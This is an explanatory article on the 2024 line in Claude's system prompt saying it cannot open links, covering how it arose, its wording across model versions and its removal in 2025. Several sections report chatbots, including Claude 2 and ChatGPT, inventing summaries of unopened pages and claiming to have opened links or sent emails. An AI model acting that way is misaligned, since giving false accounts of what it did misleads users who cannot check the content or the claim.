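# Claude's system-prompt instruction that it cannot open URLs, links or videos

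## What did the instruction say, and why was it added?

In mid-March 2024, soon after the Claude 3 models came out, Anthropic added a sentence to the standing instructions that its chat website and phone apps give to its AI assistant, Claude. The sentence was that Claude cannot open URLs, links or videos, and should ask the user to paste in the content instead. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from behaving as though it could open them.

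A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's first message to describe the model's situation and how it should behave. Anthropic explains in *System Prompts*, its public archive of these texts, that they supply current information, such as the date, at the start of every conversation and encourage certain habits, such as formatting code in Markdown, a plain-text formatting convention. The archive contains only the core of each prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026) describes learning, by questioning a recent model, that the core is followed by sections about tools and features, which Anthropic does not publish.

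The archive also covers only the apps. Anthropic's app prompts do not apply when developers use the same models through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive text back. Developers can write their own system prompt or use none.

### What Claude receives when someone pastes a link

Claude can draw on what it learned in training and on its context, which is the text and images supplied for that reply. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. In a chat app, the context holds the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or pictures the user has added.

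When a web browser is given an address, it contacts a server, downloads the page and displays it. A language model on its own does none of this, because it processes the address only as text. Software splits the text into tokens, the small units that the model processes, which for Claude average about 3.5 English characters each. A 70-character address therefore enters the context as roughly 20 tokens. A 1,000-word article at that address might come to 1,700 tokens, but none of them enter the context. The model has only the information in the address itself, often the name of a newspaper, a date and a few words of a headline. That can be enough for it to produce a convincing fake summary. In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, Willison (2023) made up an article's address and got ChatGPT to summarise the article.

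To bring the page itself into the context, the model needs a tool, which is a function it can call during a conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. If a user pasted a link, the model would write a request that names a page-fetching tool and the address. A separate program would download the page and insert its text into the context, and only then could the model write an answer based on the page. That program may run in a developer's own application or on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's current web search and web fetch tools run on its servers.

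The Claude apps of March 2024 had no tool for opening links. In an early help page titled *Does Claude have access to the internet?*, Anthropic answered with a plain no and described Claude as "self-contained". When a user pasted a link into the app at that time, Claude therefore received only the address, even if its reply suggested it had opened the link.

A reply that described the page anyway would be a hallucination. Anthropic's spring 2024 developer documentation included *Minimizing hallucinations*, which applies the word to text that is factually incorrect, or that is inconsistent with or irrelevant to the given context. It adds that hallucination can occur when the model tries to fill gaps in its knowledge. Anthropic's current guide, *Reduce hallucinations*, keeps the two main criteria, factual error and inconsistency with the context. The second matters more here. If Claude sees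 an address containing the words "council approves tram line" and reports that the council voted for the tram line, the report may well be true, but it has no basis in anything Claude received from the page, and the user can't distinguish the correct guess from the details around it.

Anthropic also used the word "hallucinate" for mistakes about what Claude can do. Its early support article *Claude is producing links that don't work* warned that Claude can sometimes "hallucinate its capabilities" while trying to be helpful, and that it had no internet access even if it claimed to. When Claude summarizes a page it hasn't opened, it makes both kinds of mistake: it falsely suggests that it opened the page, and it invents the contents. The sentence that Anthropic added in March 2024 addresses the false suggestion directly and the invented contents only indirectly.

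### Why Anthropic uses system prompts

Amanda Askell, a research scientist at Anthropic who works on these prompts, posted the Claude 3 system prompt on Twitter on 6 March 2024 and explained it piece by piece. Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, drew attention to the thread the next day, and Mark Carrigan, in *What makes Claude Claude?*, copied out both the prompt and Askell's comments. Askell gave two reasons for having a system prompt. It lets Anthropic give the model "live" information, such as today's date, which training cannot supply in advance. It also lets Anthropic adjust the model after training and "tweak behaviors until the next finetune", which is a further round of training on additional data.

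Much of the March prompt consisted of adjustments of this kind, and the comments explain which faults particular lines were meant to correct. Anthropic had found Claude a bit more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, so it added a line about helping people express views that many others share. That line could then lead Claude to treat questions as two-sided when Anthropic thought they were not, so Anthropic added another line to counteract it.

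Askell said more about system prompts in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). A system prompt is easy to revise, and Askell saw revising it as a way of "patching issues" in a trained model, "less robust but faster" than the alternatives. Askell's example was Claude's habit of starting replies with "Certainly". Anthropic banned the word in the prompt, then removed the ban once better training had reduced the habit. Askell also called the prompt a nudge. Writing "never" in it does not make Claude comply every time; the hope is that Claude slips perhaps a couple of percent of the time, when it might otherwise have slipped 20 or 30 percent. Those figures were illustrative, not measured, but they are a useful guide to how much a line in a system prompt can do.

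Breunig (2025), an outside reader of the prompts, called many of their lines "hot-fixes" in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, meaning short instructions used until a more lasting fix is ready. Claude 4's prompt dropped the hot-fixes in its predecessor's. When Breunig tried a trick question, asking how many R's there are in "strawberry", the new model answered correctly without an instruction. Breunig concluded that training had almost certainly replaced the hot-fixes. One trick question is weak evidence for all of them, but the conclusion agrees with Askell's account.

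The link instruction fits both of Askell's reasons. The statement that Claude cannot open URLs is information about its surroundings, like the date. It was true of the Claude apps in March 2024, but it didn't apply everywhere the model was used, because a developer's program could always fetch a page and pass along the text. A model trained to deny any access to web pages would have been wrong inside such a program. That is a reason to put the fact in the apps' prompt instead of training it into the model, although Anthropic has not said this was its reason. The rest of the sentence, on what Claude should do when a user expects it to open something, adjusts its behaviour.

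### How the line arrived

The prompt that Askell posted is dated 4 March 2024 and does not mention URLs, links, videos or hallucination. The full copies from Carrigan and in The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* both show this. The prompt gives Claude's name and maker, the date, and August 2023 as the point where Claude's knowledge stops. It tells Claude to answer simple questions briefly and hard ones at greater length. It also covers contested views, stereotyping and controversial topics, and lists the kinds of work Claude is happy to do. It ends by telling Claude not to mention any of this unless it bears directly on the user's question.

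Alex Albert, who then worked on prompt engineering at Anthropic, said the company had added a line in mid-March "to prevent Claude from thinking it can open URLs". Willison (2024) reproduced his statement, which quoted the line in full, on 18 April. The same sentence appears word for word in the archive's prompt for Claude Opus 3 dated 12 July 2024, which confirms the wording. Albert did not name the day, but Anthropic added the line within a couple of weeks of the prompt that Askell had posted.

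Albert's statement gives the instruction's purpose and text, but no example of the behaviour or count of complaints. Still, a company seldom writes such a line without cause. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared reading these prompts to reading warning signs, which tend to suggest that somebody once did what they warn against.

As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, only the prompt changed. Three days before Albert's statement appeared, Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton, also of Anthropic, replying to complaints that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Clinton said that the model files were the same as at launch and that the servers loaded them from a frozen copy. He was not discussing links, but if the files had not changed, the model that received the new sentence in mid-March was the same one that had been acting as if it could open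 links a few days earlier. Users who noticed a difference in how the app handled links were not imagining it, because the prompt had changed.

### The line, clause by clause

The sentence begins with a statement of fact about Claude: "It cannot open URLs, links, or videos". Claude is "it" because Anthropic wrote these prompts as third-person descriptions of the assistant. URLs and links overlap, since a link leads to a URL and both arrive in a chat box as text. Videos are probably mentioned separately because people paste links to them and ask what they contain.

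The instruction then gives the condition for acting on this fact, which is that "the interlocutor" (the user) "is expecting Claude to do so". A link in the conversation does not meet this condition by itself. A user who pastes only a link and types "thoughts?" clearly expects Claude to open it, but one who asks for a spelling check of an essay with links in its footnotes does not. In less clear cases Claude has to judge, and it may interrupt a user who only wanted the spelling checked or miss an expectation that the user never stated.

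When the condition holds, Claude "clarifies the situation", which most naturally means telling the user that it cannot open the URL, link or video. Anthropic did not prescribe any wording or ask for an apology or an explanation of how language models work.

The last part of the instruction gives a workaround, which is to have the user paste "the relevant text or image content directly into the conversation". This works because pasting puts the text itself into the context, which a link does not do. The early help page on internet access already told users that they could give Claude text from the internet and ask it to work on that. With the new line, Claude itself gave users this advice when they needed it, so they didn't have to look for a help page. The workaround is less convenient for videos, because the user has to find a transcript or take a still image.

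Suppose a user pastes the address of a newspaper article about a tram line and writes, "Can you give me the main points?" A reply that follows the instruction might read: "I can't open links, so I haven't seen this article. If you paste the text here, I'll pick out the main points." If the user had included the article's text with the address, Claude could have summarised it without needing to clarify anything.

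The instruction contains no exceptions, though some cases might seem to deserve one. A famous speech or a much-copied essay may have appeared so often in the training data that Claude could describe it fairly well from memory. If Claude followed the instruction strictly, it would still ask the user for the text, even if the link were to the Gettysburg Address, for example.

A more serious gap is that the sentence doesn't mention making up a page's contents. A reply could satisfy every clause by explaining that Claude cannot open links and asking for the text, but still mislead the user by adding that, judging from the address, the council approved the tram line by nine votes to four. The instruction depends on a model that has been told it cannot open links also refraining from describing what it has not read. It is reasonable to expect that of a person, but knowing whether Claude does it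 requires evidence of how it behaves.

The instruction also applied only in Anthropic's apps. When someone used the same model through the API, its context contained no such instruction unless the developer had written one. Anthropic warned developers in its spring 2024 guide to minimizing hallucinations that Claude "does not have internet access", but that warning was written for people reading the documentation and was not given to the model.

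### The companion rule on citations

The archive's prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5, dated 12 July 2024, and Claude Haiku 3.5, dated 22 October 2024, contain a slightly reworded link instruction and a rule about citations. Under this rule, when Claude mentions or cites particular articles, papers or books, it should let the user know that it "doesn't have access to search or a database and may hallucinate citations", and that the user should check them. The July prompt for Claude Opus 3 has the link instruction but not the citation rule. It does have a reminder about hallucination for very obscure subjects, which was missing from the March prompt.

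Both rules address something Claude lacks. When a user shares a link, Claude stops and asks for the material, but when it gives citations, it goes ahead and adds a warning. This is probably because a user who shares a link can usually open the page and copy its text, while a user who asks for papers on a subject has nothing to paste and may be better served by a list with a warning than by no list. Anthropic did not explain the difference, so this is a guess.

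The citation rule is also more explicit about the risk of invention, since it uses the word "hallucinate". The two rules overlap when a user links to an article. If Claude Sonnet 3.5 ignored the link instruction and described the article anyway, the citation rule would still call for a warning, so the user would at least get a caution along with the invented summary.

Anthropic later made the rule stricter. In a version of the Haiku 3.5 prompt that already lists the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude should tell people what it knows about a niche topic but avoid citing particular works. It should also explain that it cannot share such information without search or a database. This is closer to the link instruction, since Claude should hold back the details when it has no access.

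### Testing a line in a system prompt

In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on 10 December, Askell recommended starting from tests when writing a system prompt: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." The writer first collects messages to which the model does not ordinarily respond as the writer wants, then finds a prompt that makes those tests pass. Next, the writer looks for messages to which the model misapplies the prompt, and corrects the wording. The writer then expands the test set and repeats the process.

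For links, the failing messages would include bare URLs, URLs with a question attached, video links, and URLs of pages that do not exist, since any description of those pages must be false. The search for cases where the instruction is misapplied would turn up essays with links in their footnotes and questions about what the parts of a URL mean. A prompt that made Claude state its limits whenever it saw a URL would fail on these cases. The condition about what the user expects looks like a fix for this, but it could equally have been in the first draft.

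Anthropic does not appear to have published a test set or test results for the link instruction. Albert gave its purpose and wording, the archive contains the prompts without results, and Askell described the method only in general terms, about nine months after the line was added. Some testing is likely, because Askell said in the November interview that work on a system prompt involved trying it against thousands of messages. But none of these sources gives a figure for how often Claude acted as though it had opened a link before or after the change.

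There is no public record of how much the 2024 sentence about links helped, or of any side effects. Anthropic did publish such a record for a later line in the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After complaints about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one of these tests showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and promised to run a broad set of tests on every later change to that prompt.

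## Why would a chatbot describe a page it has never opened?

A language model writes by continuing text. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given everything already in its context. Software picks one token, adds it to the end, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply x, made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, in a context c is the product of the probabilities at each step:

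p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The model makes this calculation whether or not c contains the information needed for a good answer. If c is only a URL and a request for a summary, the model still ranks the possible continuations, and a summary may well rank highest.

### What an address gives away

Several years before Claude existed, researchers at the software company Salesforce showed how much a language model can get from a web address. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model partly on web pages, with each page's address placed before its text, so the model learned how addresses relate to the text that follows them. When the researchers gave it addresses that led nowhere, it wrote articles to fit them.

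Given an invented CNN address containing the words "us-president-meets-british-pm" and a date in September 2007, the model produced a news report about George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair at 10 Downing Street. When the researchers changed the year to 2014, the leaders became Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 they were Donald Trump and Theresa May. An address ending in "star-spotted" led to an astronomy story when the site was CNN and to a sighting of the actor Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site. The section of the site also changed the story, with George Clooney talking about acting under "style" and about the Trump administration under "politics".

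The meeting in the 2007 report could not have taken place as described, because Blair had left office that June. The model still said it lasted about an hour and quoted Blair on what the two men had discussed.

Keskar and colleagues built their model to use web addresses, and chatbot developers may not have prepared their training data the same way. But ordinary web text contains many addresses beside headlines, quotations and descriptions of the pages they lead to, so a model trained on it has many chances to learn similar patterns.

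Here is an invented address for a local newspaper:

`eastmere-courier.example/politics/2024/02/14/council-approves-tram-line-despite-cost-fears`

| Part of the address | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| eastmere-courier | A newspaper, probably local to a place called Eastmere |
| politics | A report on public affairs |
| 2024/02/14 | The date of publication, a Wednesday |
| council-approves-tram-line | Who made a decision, and what it was |
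| despite-cost-fears | Somebody objected to the cost |

Suppose a user pastes this address into a chatbot that cannot open links, asks for a summary, and gets this:

> Eastmere's council voted nine to four on Tuesday evening to approve a new tram line. The £180 million line will connect the railway station with the hospital. Supporters say it will reduce congestion, but opponents warned that it could go over budget. Work is due to start next year.

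The first sentence comes entirely from the address, and the one about opponents mostly does, since people with cost fears tend to worry about budgets. "Tuesday evening" is a guess based on custom, since many councils meet in the evening and a newspaper would report the meeting the next day. Supporters of tram lines usually promise less congestion. All of this could easily be true. The vote, the price, the route and the starting date have no basis in the address, but the model fills them in because reports of council decisions usually include such details.

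Even details taken from the address can mislead. If, according to the article, a committee had approved the line but the full council had yet to vote, a summary based on the headline would miss that.

### Why the missing page goes unnoticed

Like the page's address, the user's request for a summary makes the model more likely to write one. In the text that models learn from, summaries often follow such requests. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior, generally teaches it to do what users ask.

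When a browser can't load a page, it displays an error. A chatbot with no tool for opening links gets no error, because no software tried to load the page, and nothing in its context marks the page's text as missing. To answer properly, the chatbot has to infer that it has neither the text nor a way to fetch it.

A reply that begins "The article reports" is likely to go on to describe an article, because those words become part of the context, while one that begins "I can't open" is less likely to. A model can produce either opening because chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves a little for Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so random selection will sometimes pick one of those. This randomness may also explain why some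 chatbots handled links so inconsistently.

In its early guide for developers, Anthropic recommended giving Claude "an out", meaning explicit permission to answer "I don't know". The link instruction does something similar, which should make Claude more likely to begin its reply with a refusal.

### Willison's experiments with ChatGPT

In March 2023, ChatGPT could not open links, and Willison tried to correct people who were sure it could. One example that had convinced people used a real Microsoft page listing the Intel processors that work with a version of Windows 11. ChatGPT produced a list when asked for the processors on that page, but it could have learned about supported processors in training.

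Willison therefore made up web addresses for four nonexistent articles about Taylor Swift on the technology news site Ars Technica, and asked ChatGPT to summarise each one.

| Subject in the address | Date in the address | ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|---|
| Swift is secretly a panda | March 2023 | Declined, calling the article entirely fictional |
| Swift discovers a new breed of panda | March 2023 | Declined, adding that Ars Technica does not publish fake news |
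| Swift argues for science education | March 2023 | Declined, because the event was still in the future |
| Swift argues for science education | March 2021 | Summarised the article |

The summary described a tweet in which Swift thanked science teachers to mark a teaching association's conference. It mentioned Swift's support for the 2017 March for Science and ended with the benefits of celebrity endorsements. This address differed from the previous one only by a single digit in the year.

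ChatGPT could not check whether any of the pages existed, but it never said in its three refusals that it could not open links. It declined when the address described something absurd or contained a date that it took to be in the future. To a user, this looks very much as if the program had visited the site and found nothing there. Willison admitted that after the first two refusals he briefly wondered whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had added the ability to open links after all.

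GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, did only a little better. When Willison gave it the Microsoft address, it said it could not access live websites, then listed some generations of supported processors from memory. When he gave it the 2021 address about science education, it again invented an article, this time an opinion piece that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica. Willison could find no pattern in when GPT-4 refused and when it invented content.

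Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could consult stored copies of web pages, was more honest about the same address. It searched for the words in the address, told Willison that the article was not available, and offered information about Swift from other sources.

This no longer describes ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing a browsing mode within weeks, and in August 2024 Willison marked the article as out of date. But ChatGPT could still invent content when a site blocked it from browsing, as Willison (2024) noted in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*.

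### Why people believed the summaries

Some of the summaries were partly right. In Fast Company's *This ChatGPT feature has huge potential—but really needs work*, a writer for the business magazine asked ChatGPT what it could do, and its answer included summarising. The writer then gave it links to five of their own recent articles. ChatGPT said an article about three browser extensions covered five, and named none of the right ones. But it got the first three sentences on Zoom backgrounds nearly right, along with two of the three pieces of advice in an article about phishing. For an article on iPhone features, it named two correctly, left out three and added four that were not there.

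The Fast Company writer could spot the errors because they had written the articles. Someone using the summaries to decide what to read, as the writer had originally planned, would have had nothing to compare them with. ChatGPT did better with books, when the writer gave it titles instead of links. It described the novel *First Blood* accurately until the last sentence, where it got the ending wrong. Well-known books have many summaries online, so a model can describe them from training. If a user had pasted a link to such a book, a good answer would have looked like proof that the link worked. The writer guessed that ChatGPT was assembling what it knew about each topic, but still treated link summaries as a feature that needed improvement.

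Asking the chatbot about its abilities doesn't settle the matter either. Willison gave ChatGPT a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could view. It correctly replied that it could not access the document, but then asked for the text or a "publicly accessible link", which it could not have opened either. The second entry in Willison's series *Misconceptions about large language models* warns against asking these systems questions about themselves. A model generates answers about itself the same way it generates any other text. Unless its context lists the tools it has, it must rely on what it learned in training, and much of that concerns people and other software.

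Anthropic's help article on hallucinated capabilities covers a wider set of such mistakes. Its title mentions links that don't work and false claims to have sent emails or produced external documents. The early version explained that Claude could do none of this because it could only produce text in the chat. As with links, a model asked to send an email can write "I've sent it", which is a natural reply, without sending anything. The version dated 16 March 2026 warns only about tools that are not "explicitly integrated" with Claude.

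Claude's abilities also differed between products. *Claude now in Slack*, Anthropic's announcement of an early version for the workplace chat service, says that Claude could open specific links users shared with it there, although it had no general internet access. The announcement also warns that Claude "may incorrectly assess its own ability or memory". Someone who had watched Claude read a web page in Slack had good reason to expect it to do the same on Anthropic's website.

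### How Claude recognises what it does not know

Later research at Anthropic identified part of what makes Claude decline a question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how some features strengthen or suppress others, then altered features to see whether the reply changed.

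One of their tests used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Outside a chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model answered with a sport, in some cases chess.

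The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), once the model has settled on answering in such cases, it confabulates, producing something plausible.

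That last step fits the invented summaries well. Familiar names in an address, such as Taylor Swift and Ars Technica, might suppress the "can't answer" features even though the page is missing, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. Their examples of hallucination concern facts that a model might have learned in training, and none involves a link or an absent document. A model could be good at recognising unfamiliar names and still fail to detect that it had never received an article. Familiarity alone also cannot explain Willison's results, because the same two names appeared in all four addresses and ChatGPT, admittedly a different model, wrote a summary for only one.

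The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, even for the questions this account covers. They had to alter features very strongly to get interesting effects, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

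### Claude before the instruction

Few documented cases of Claude inventing a page's contents survive from before mid-March 2024. Three give some detail, and all three appear to come from 2023. None involves Claude 3, the model that first received the link instruction.

The earliest example is in Willison's *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. On 27 July 2023, Willison asked Claude to summarise a web page that did not exist, and Claude made up its contents. By then, Anthropic's website had begun to display a notice above such replies warning that Claude could not visit links.

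In a second case, described in ZDNET's *4 things Claude AI can do that ChatGPT can't*, the reviewer gave Claude only the link to a *Wall Street Journal* article on restaurant tipping in Chicago, then the full text for comparison. The summary from the link placed the dispute in New York. If the address mentioned tipping but not Chicago, that would be an understandable guess, particularly because the newspaper is based in New York. The reviewer found hallucinations about a third of the time with links, but did not say how many links were tried. Since Claude had opened none of them, the figure reflects only how often the reviewer noticed a mistake.

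ZDNET's reviewer, by contrast, wondered whether Claude could get past the newspaper's paywall, because the summary from the link resembled the one from the pasted text. The surviving copy of the article discusses Claude 3, but the technology site BGR quoted the passage about paywalls on 10 September 2023, in *5 things you can do with Claude 2’s chatbot but not ChatGPT*, so the reviewer probably tested Claude 2. BGR told its readers that Claude would read links they pasted in, and suggested that getting around paywalls might be another advantage over ChatGPT.

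The clearest comparison comes from *AI Chatbot Comparison*, an undated video lesson by the online programming school Treehouse that calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024. The presenter gave Claude a link to an OpenAI post about new voice and image features in ChatGPT. Claude's summary got the general subject right, but it claimed that ChatGPT could now take in videos, included "unsupervised learning techniques" that weren't in the post, and credited Anthropic, which had no part in the features, with a focus on safety while developing them. When the presenter pasted in the post's text, Claude produced one of the best summaries in the comparison.

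However, Everyday AI's newsletter *AI Chatbots are lying about the internet!*, from about the end of July 2023, reported that Claude 2 now told users it could not read links. This may mean that Claude sometimes declined, or it may refer to the notice Willison had seen that same week.

Claude invented a summary in both Willison's test and Treehouse's despite the notice, which in the Treehouse video reads "Claude can't visit links. Responses may contain hallucinations". The notice was a warning to the user, and nothing suggests that the model received it. The March 2024 instruction put the same fact into Claude's context.

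## Which versions of Claude carried the instruction, and when was it dropped?

Anthropic added the link instruction to the prompts for its main models in mid-March 2024 and kept it for about eleven months. The instruction still appears in the Claude Sonnet 3.5 prompt dated 22 November 2024, but not in the prompt for the next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated 24 February 2025, or in the later prompts listed below.

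### The published record

Before August 2024, people outside Anthropic saw the prompts only when an employee posted one, as Askell had in March, or when someone got Claude to recite its own. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, reported on 26 August that Anthropic had begun to publish them in its documentation and had promised to add future changes. The first release had one prompt each for Claude Haiku 3, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all dated 12 July. (Haiku is Anthropic's name for its small, fast models, Sonnet for the middle of the range and Opus for larger ones.)

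Willison liked the lines that hinted at annoying habits Anthropic was trying to correct, such as the ban on "Certainly". He also quoted the rules on controversial topics, step-by-step reasoning and faces in photographs, but left out the link instruction, which was five months old by then.

The archive grew with each new model. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) used Claude Code to split the archive into separate documents and build a history of the changes. Willison found that by September 2026 Anthropic had replaced the single long page with an index and a page for each model.

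The table below draws on Anthropic's single-page archive, which runs to April 2026, and on two newer pages from the translated documentation, where the prompts are still in English. The two pages are Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), which covers the first public model in a new tier above Opus, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Date of prompt | Link instruction |
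|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 12 July 2024 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 3 | 12 July 2024 | Present ("interlocutor") |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 July and 9 September 2024 | Present ("user") |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 22 October and 22 November 2024 | Present ("human") |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, text only | 22 October 2024 | Present ("human") |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, text and images | 22 October 2024, but written later | Absent |
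| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | Absent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May and 31 July 2025 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 July and 5 August 2025 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Absent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September and 19 November 2025, 18 January 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October and 19 November 2025, 18 January 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025, 18 January 2026 | Absent |
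| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | Absent from the rules on products, refusals and tone |

From September 2024, each time Anthropic published a system prompt for Sonnet 3.5, it published two versions, one for text-only chats and one for chats with images. Both versions always included the link instruction. If the versions are counted separately, nine published prompts contain the instruction, and seven of them are for Sonnet 3.5.

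The instruction never covered every model in the apps. The Haiku 3 prompt, which is only seven sentences long, omits it. That prompt gives Claude's name, the date and the limit of its knowledge, with brief guidance on length, tasks and formatting. It also lacks the lines on contested views and hallucination in the Opus 3 prompt of the same date, so Anthropic seems to have kept it to the basics. Haiku 3 probably needed the instruction too, since it could not open links either. A user who switched from Opus 3 to Haiku 3 that summer would have lost the safeguard.

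### Changes in the wording

Anthropic used three versions of the instruction. In the original, which survives in the Opus 3 prompt, one sentence states the limitation and, after "so", what Claude should do about it. The user is first "the interlocutor" and then "the human" in that sentence.

For Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic split the instruction into two sentences and changed "interlocutor" to "user", but left "the human" unchanged later in the text. In October 2024 it changed "user" to "human" and removed "directly" from the request to paste content "directly into the conversation". Haiku 3.5 received the same text.

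None of these edits changes what Claude should do. The first two versions use two terms for the same person and the October version uses one, but the earlier wording is unlikely to have confused anyone. The change was not specific to links, since Anthropic made the same substitution in the reminder about hallucination on obscure subjects in the same revision. The Sonnet 3.7 prompt mostly says "the person", so the link instruction would probably have changed again if Anthropic had kept it.

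### The two prompts for Haiku 3.5

The entry for Claude Haiku 3.5 is the only one with the instruction in one version of the prompt but not the other. The heading dates both versions 22 October 2024, but Anthropic must have written the text-and-images version in February 2025 or later, because that version mentions Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the most intelligent model.

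Much of it matches the Sonnet 3.7 prompt almost word for word, including instructions on poetry, puzzles and keeping answers short. Anthropic probably worked from a shared draft. If so, a single decision explains why both prompts lack the link instruction.

Anthropic seems to have revised the text-only version of the Haiku 3.5 prompt after early August 2025 without changing the date above it. The text gives support.claude.com as the address for account questions. The prompts for Sonnet 3.5, and even the August 2025 prompt for Opus 4.1, give an address at anthropic.com, and the new address first appears in a dated entry with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The revised Haiku 3.5 text still says that Claude cannot open links.

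Anthropic therefore stopped giving the instruction to new models in February 2025. Older models may have kept it for as long as people could select them in the apps. The archive has no later entry that removes it from the Opus 3 or Sonnet 3.5 prompts.

### The instruction went before search arrived

Anthropic added web search to the Claude apps in March 2025, the month after the Sonnet 3.7 prompt, so the dates don't support the idea that it deleted the sentence because Claude could now open links.

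That prompt indicates that Claude had no search tool, since it contains the stricter citation rule, under which Claude does not cite particular works because it lacks search or a database. By May 2025, a fuller Sonnet 3.7 prompt, which Breunig analysed after a user persuaded Claude to recite it, included a web search tool. Breunig noted in a later comparison that Claude was supposed at that stage to offer a search in less obvious cases instead of running one immediately.

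For some weeks, the published prompt for Anthropic's newest model had no link instruction, and the apps had no web search. If Claude declined to summarise a linked page during that time, the cause must have been its training or an unpublished instruction.

### Why Anthropic may have dropped it

Anthropic has given no reason for dropping the instruction. Sonnet 3.7 may no longer have needed the reminder, which would fit Breunig's account of hot-fixes that later training makes unnecessary. Such fixes in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt include instructions to number letters before counting them and to quote a classic puzzle's conditions before solving it. Breunig explains that the puzzle instruction helps keep the model from giving the familiar answer when someone has slightly altered the puzzle.

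One of the new lines Breunig found in the Claude 4 prompt told Claude not to begin by praising the user's question. Breunig linked it to OpenAI's trouble with a flattering version of GPT-4o about a month earlier, which would have been too late for Anthropic to retrain Claude before the release. The line was still in the Opus 4.1 prompt in August 2025, but was gone from the prompt for the next model, Sonnet 4.5, in September.

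The link instruction also disappeared between one model and the next. But Breunig's comparison starts with Sonnet 3.7, whose prompt no longer included it, so the "strawberry" test and the other examples are only indirect evidence. Training cannot change whether the app has a tool for opening links, but it could teach Claude to check whether it had received a page or had any way to get one. A model that did this reliably would not need the instruction.

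Training may not have solved the problem completely. In November 2025 Anthropic added a related warning to the prompt for Opus 4.5, that a message may imply an image is present when the user has forgotten to upload it, and that Claude "has to check for itself". Anthropic widened this from images to files in the Fable 5 prompt. The warning doesn't cover web pages, but it concerns the same basic mistake of answering as though something had arrived when it had not. Even if Sonnet 3.7 had learned to avoid that mistake in general, later models apparently still needed help with it.

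Anthropic can also restore a hot-fix after dropping it. The prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". This ban was missing from the prompts for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, but Willison noticed that it was back in Fable 5.1. Anthropic may drop a line because it thinks a fault is under control, but that doesn't prove the fault has gone. There is no sign that the link instruction has returned in the same way. Willison's account of the changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 covers song lyrics, copyrighted characters and drug information, but doesn't mention opening links.

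The two Haiku 3.5 prompts also complicate the case for training. If both were for the same trained model, Anthropic removed the instruction from one of them without retraining. However, they give different knowledge cutoffs, July 2024 in the text-only version and early December 2024 in the other. Anthropic may have updated the model, or one of the dates may be a mistake.

Another possibility is that Anthropic removed the sentence to prepare for search. It must have been working on the feature by February 2025, and a flat statement that Claude could not open links would soon have conflicted with it. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic could have waited to remove the sentence until search became available.

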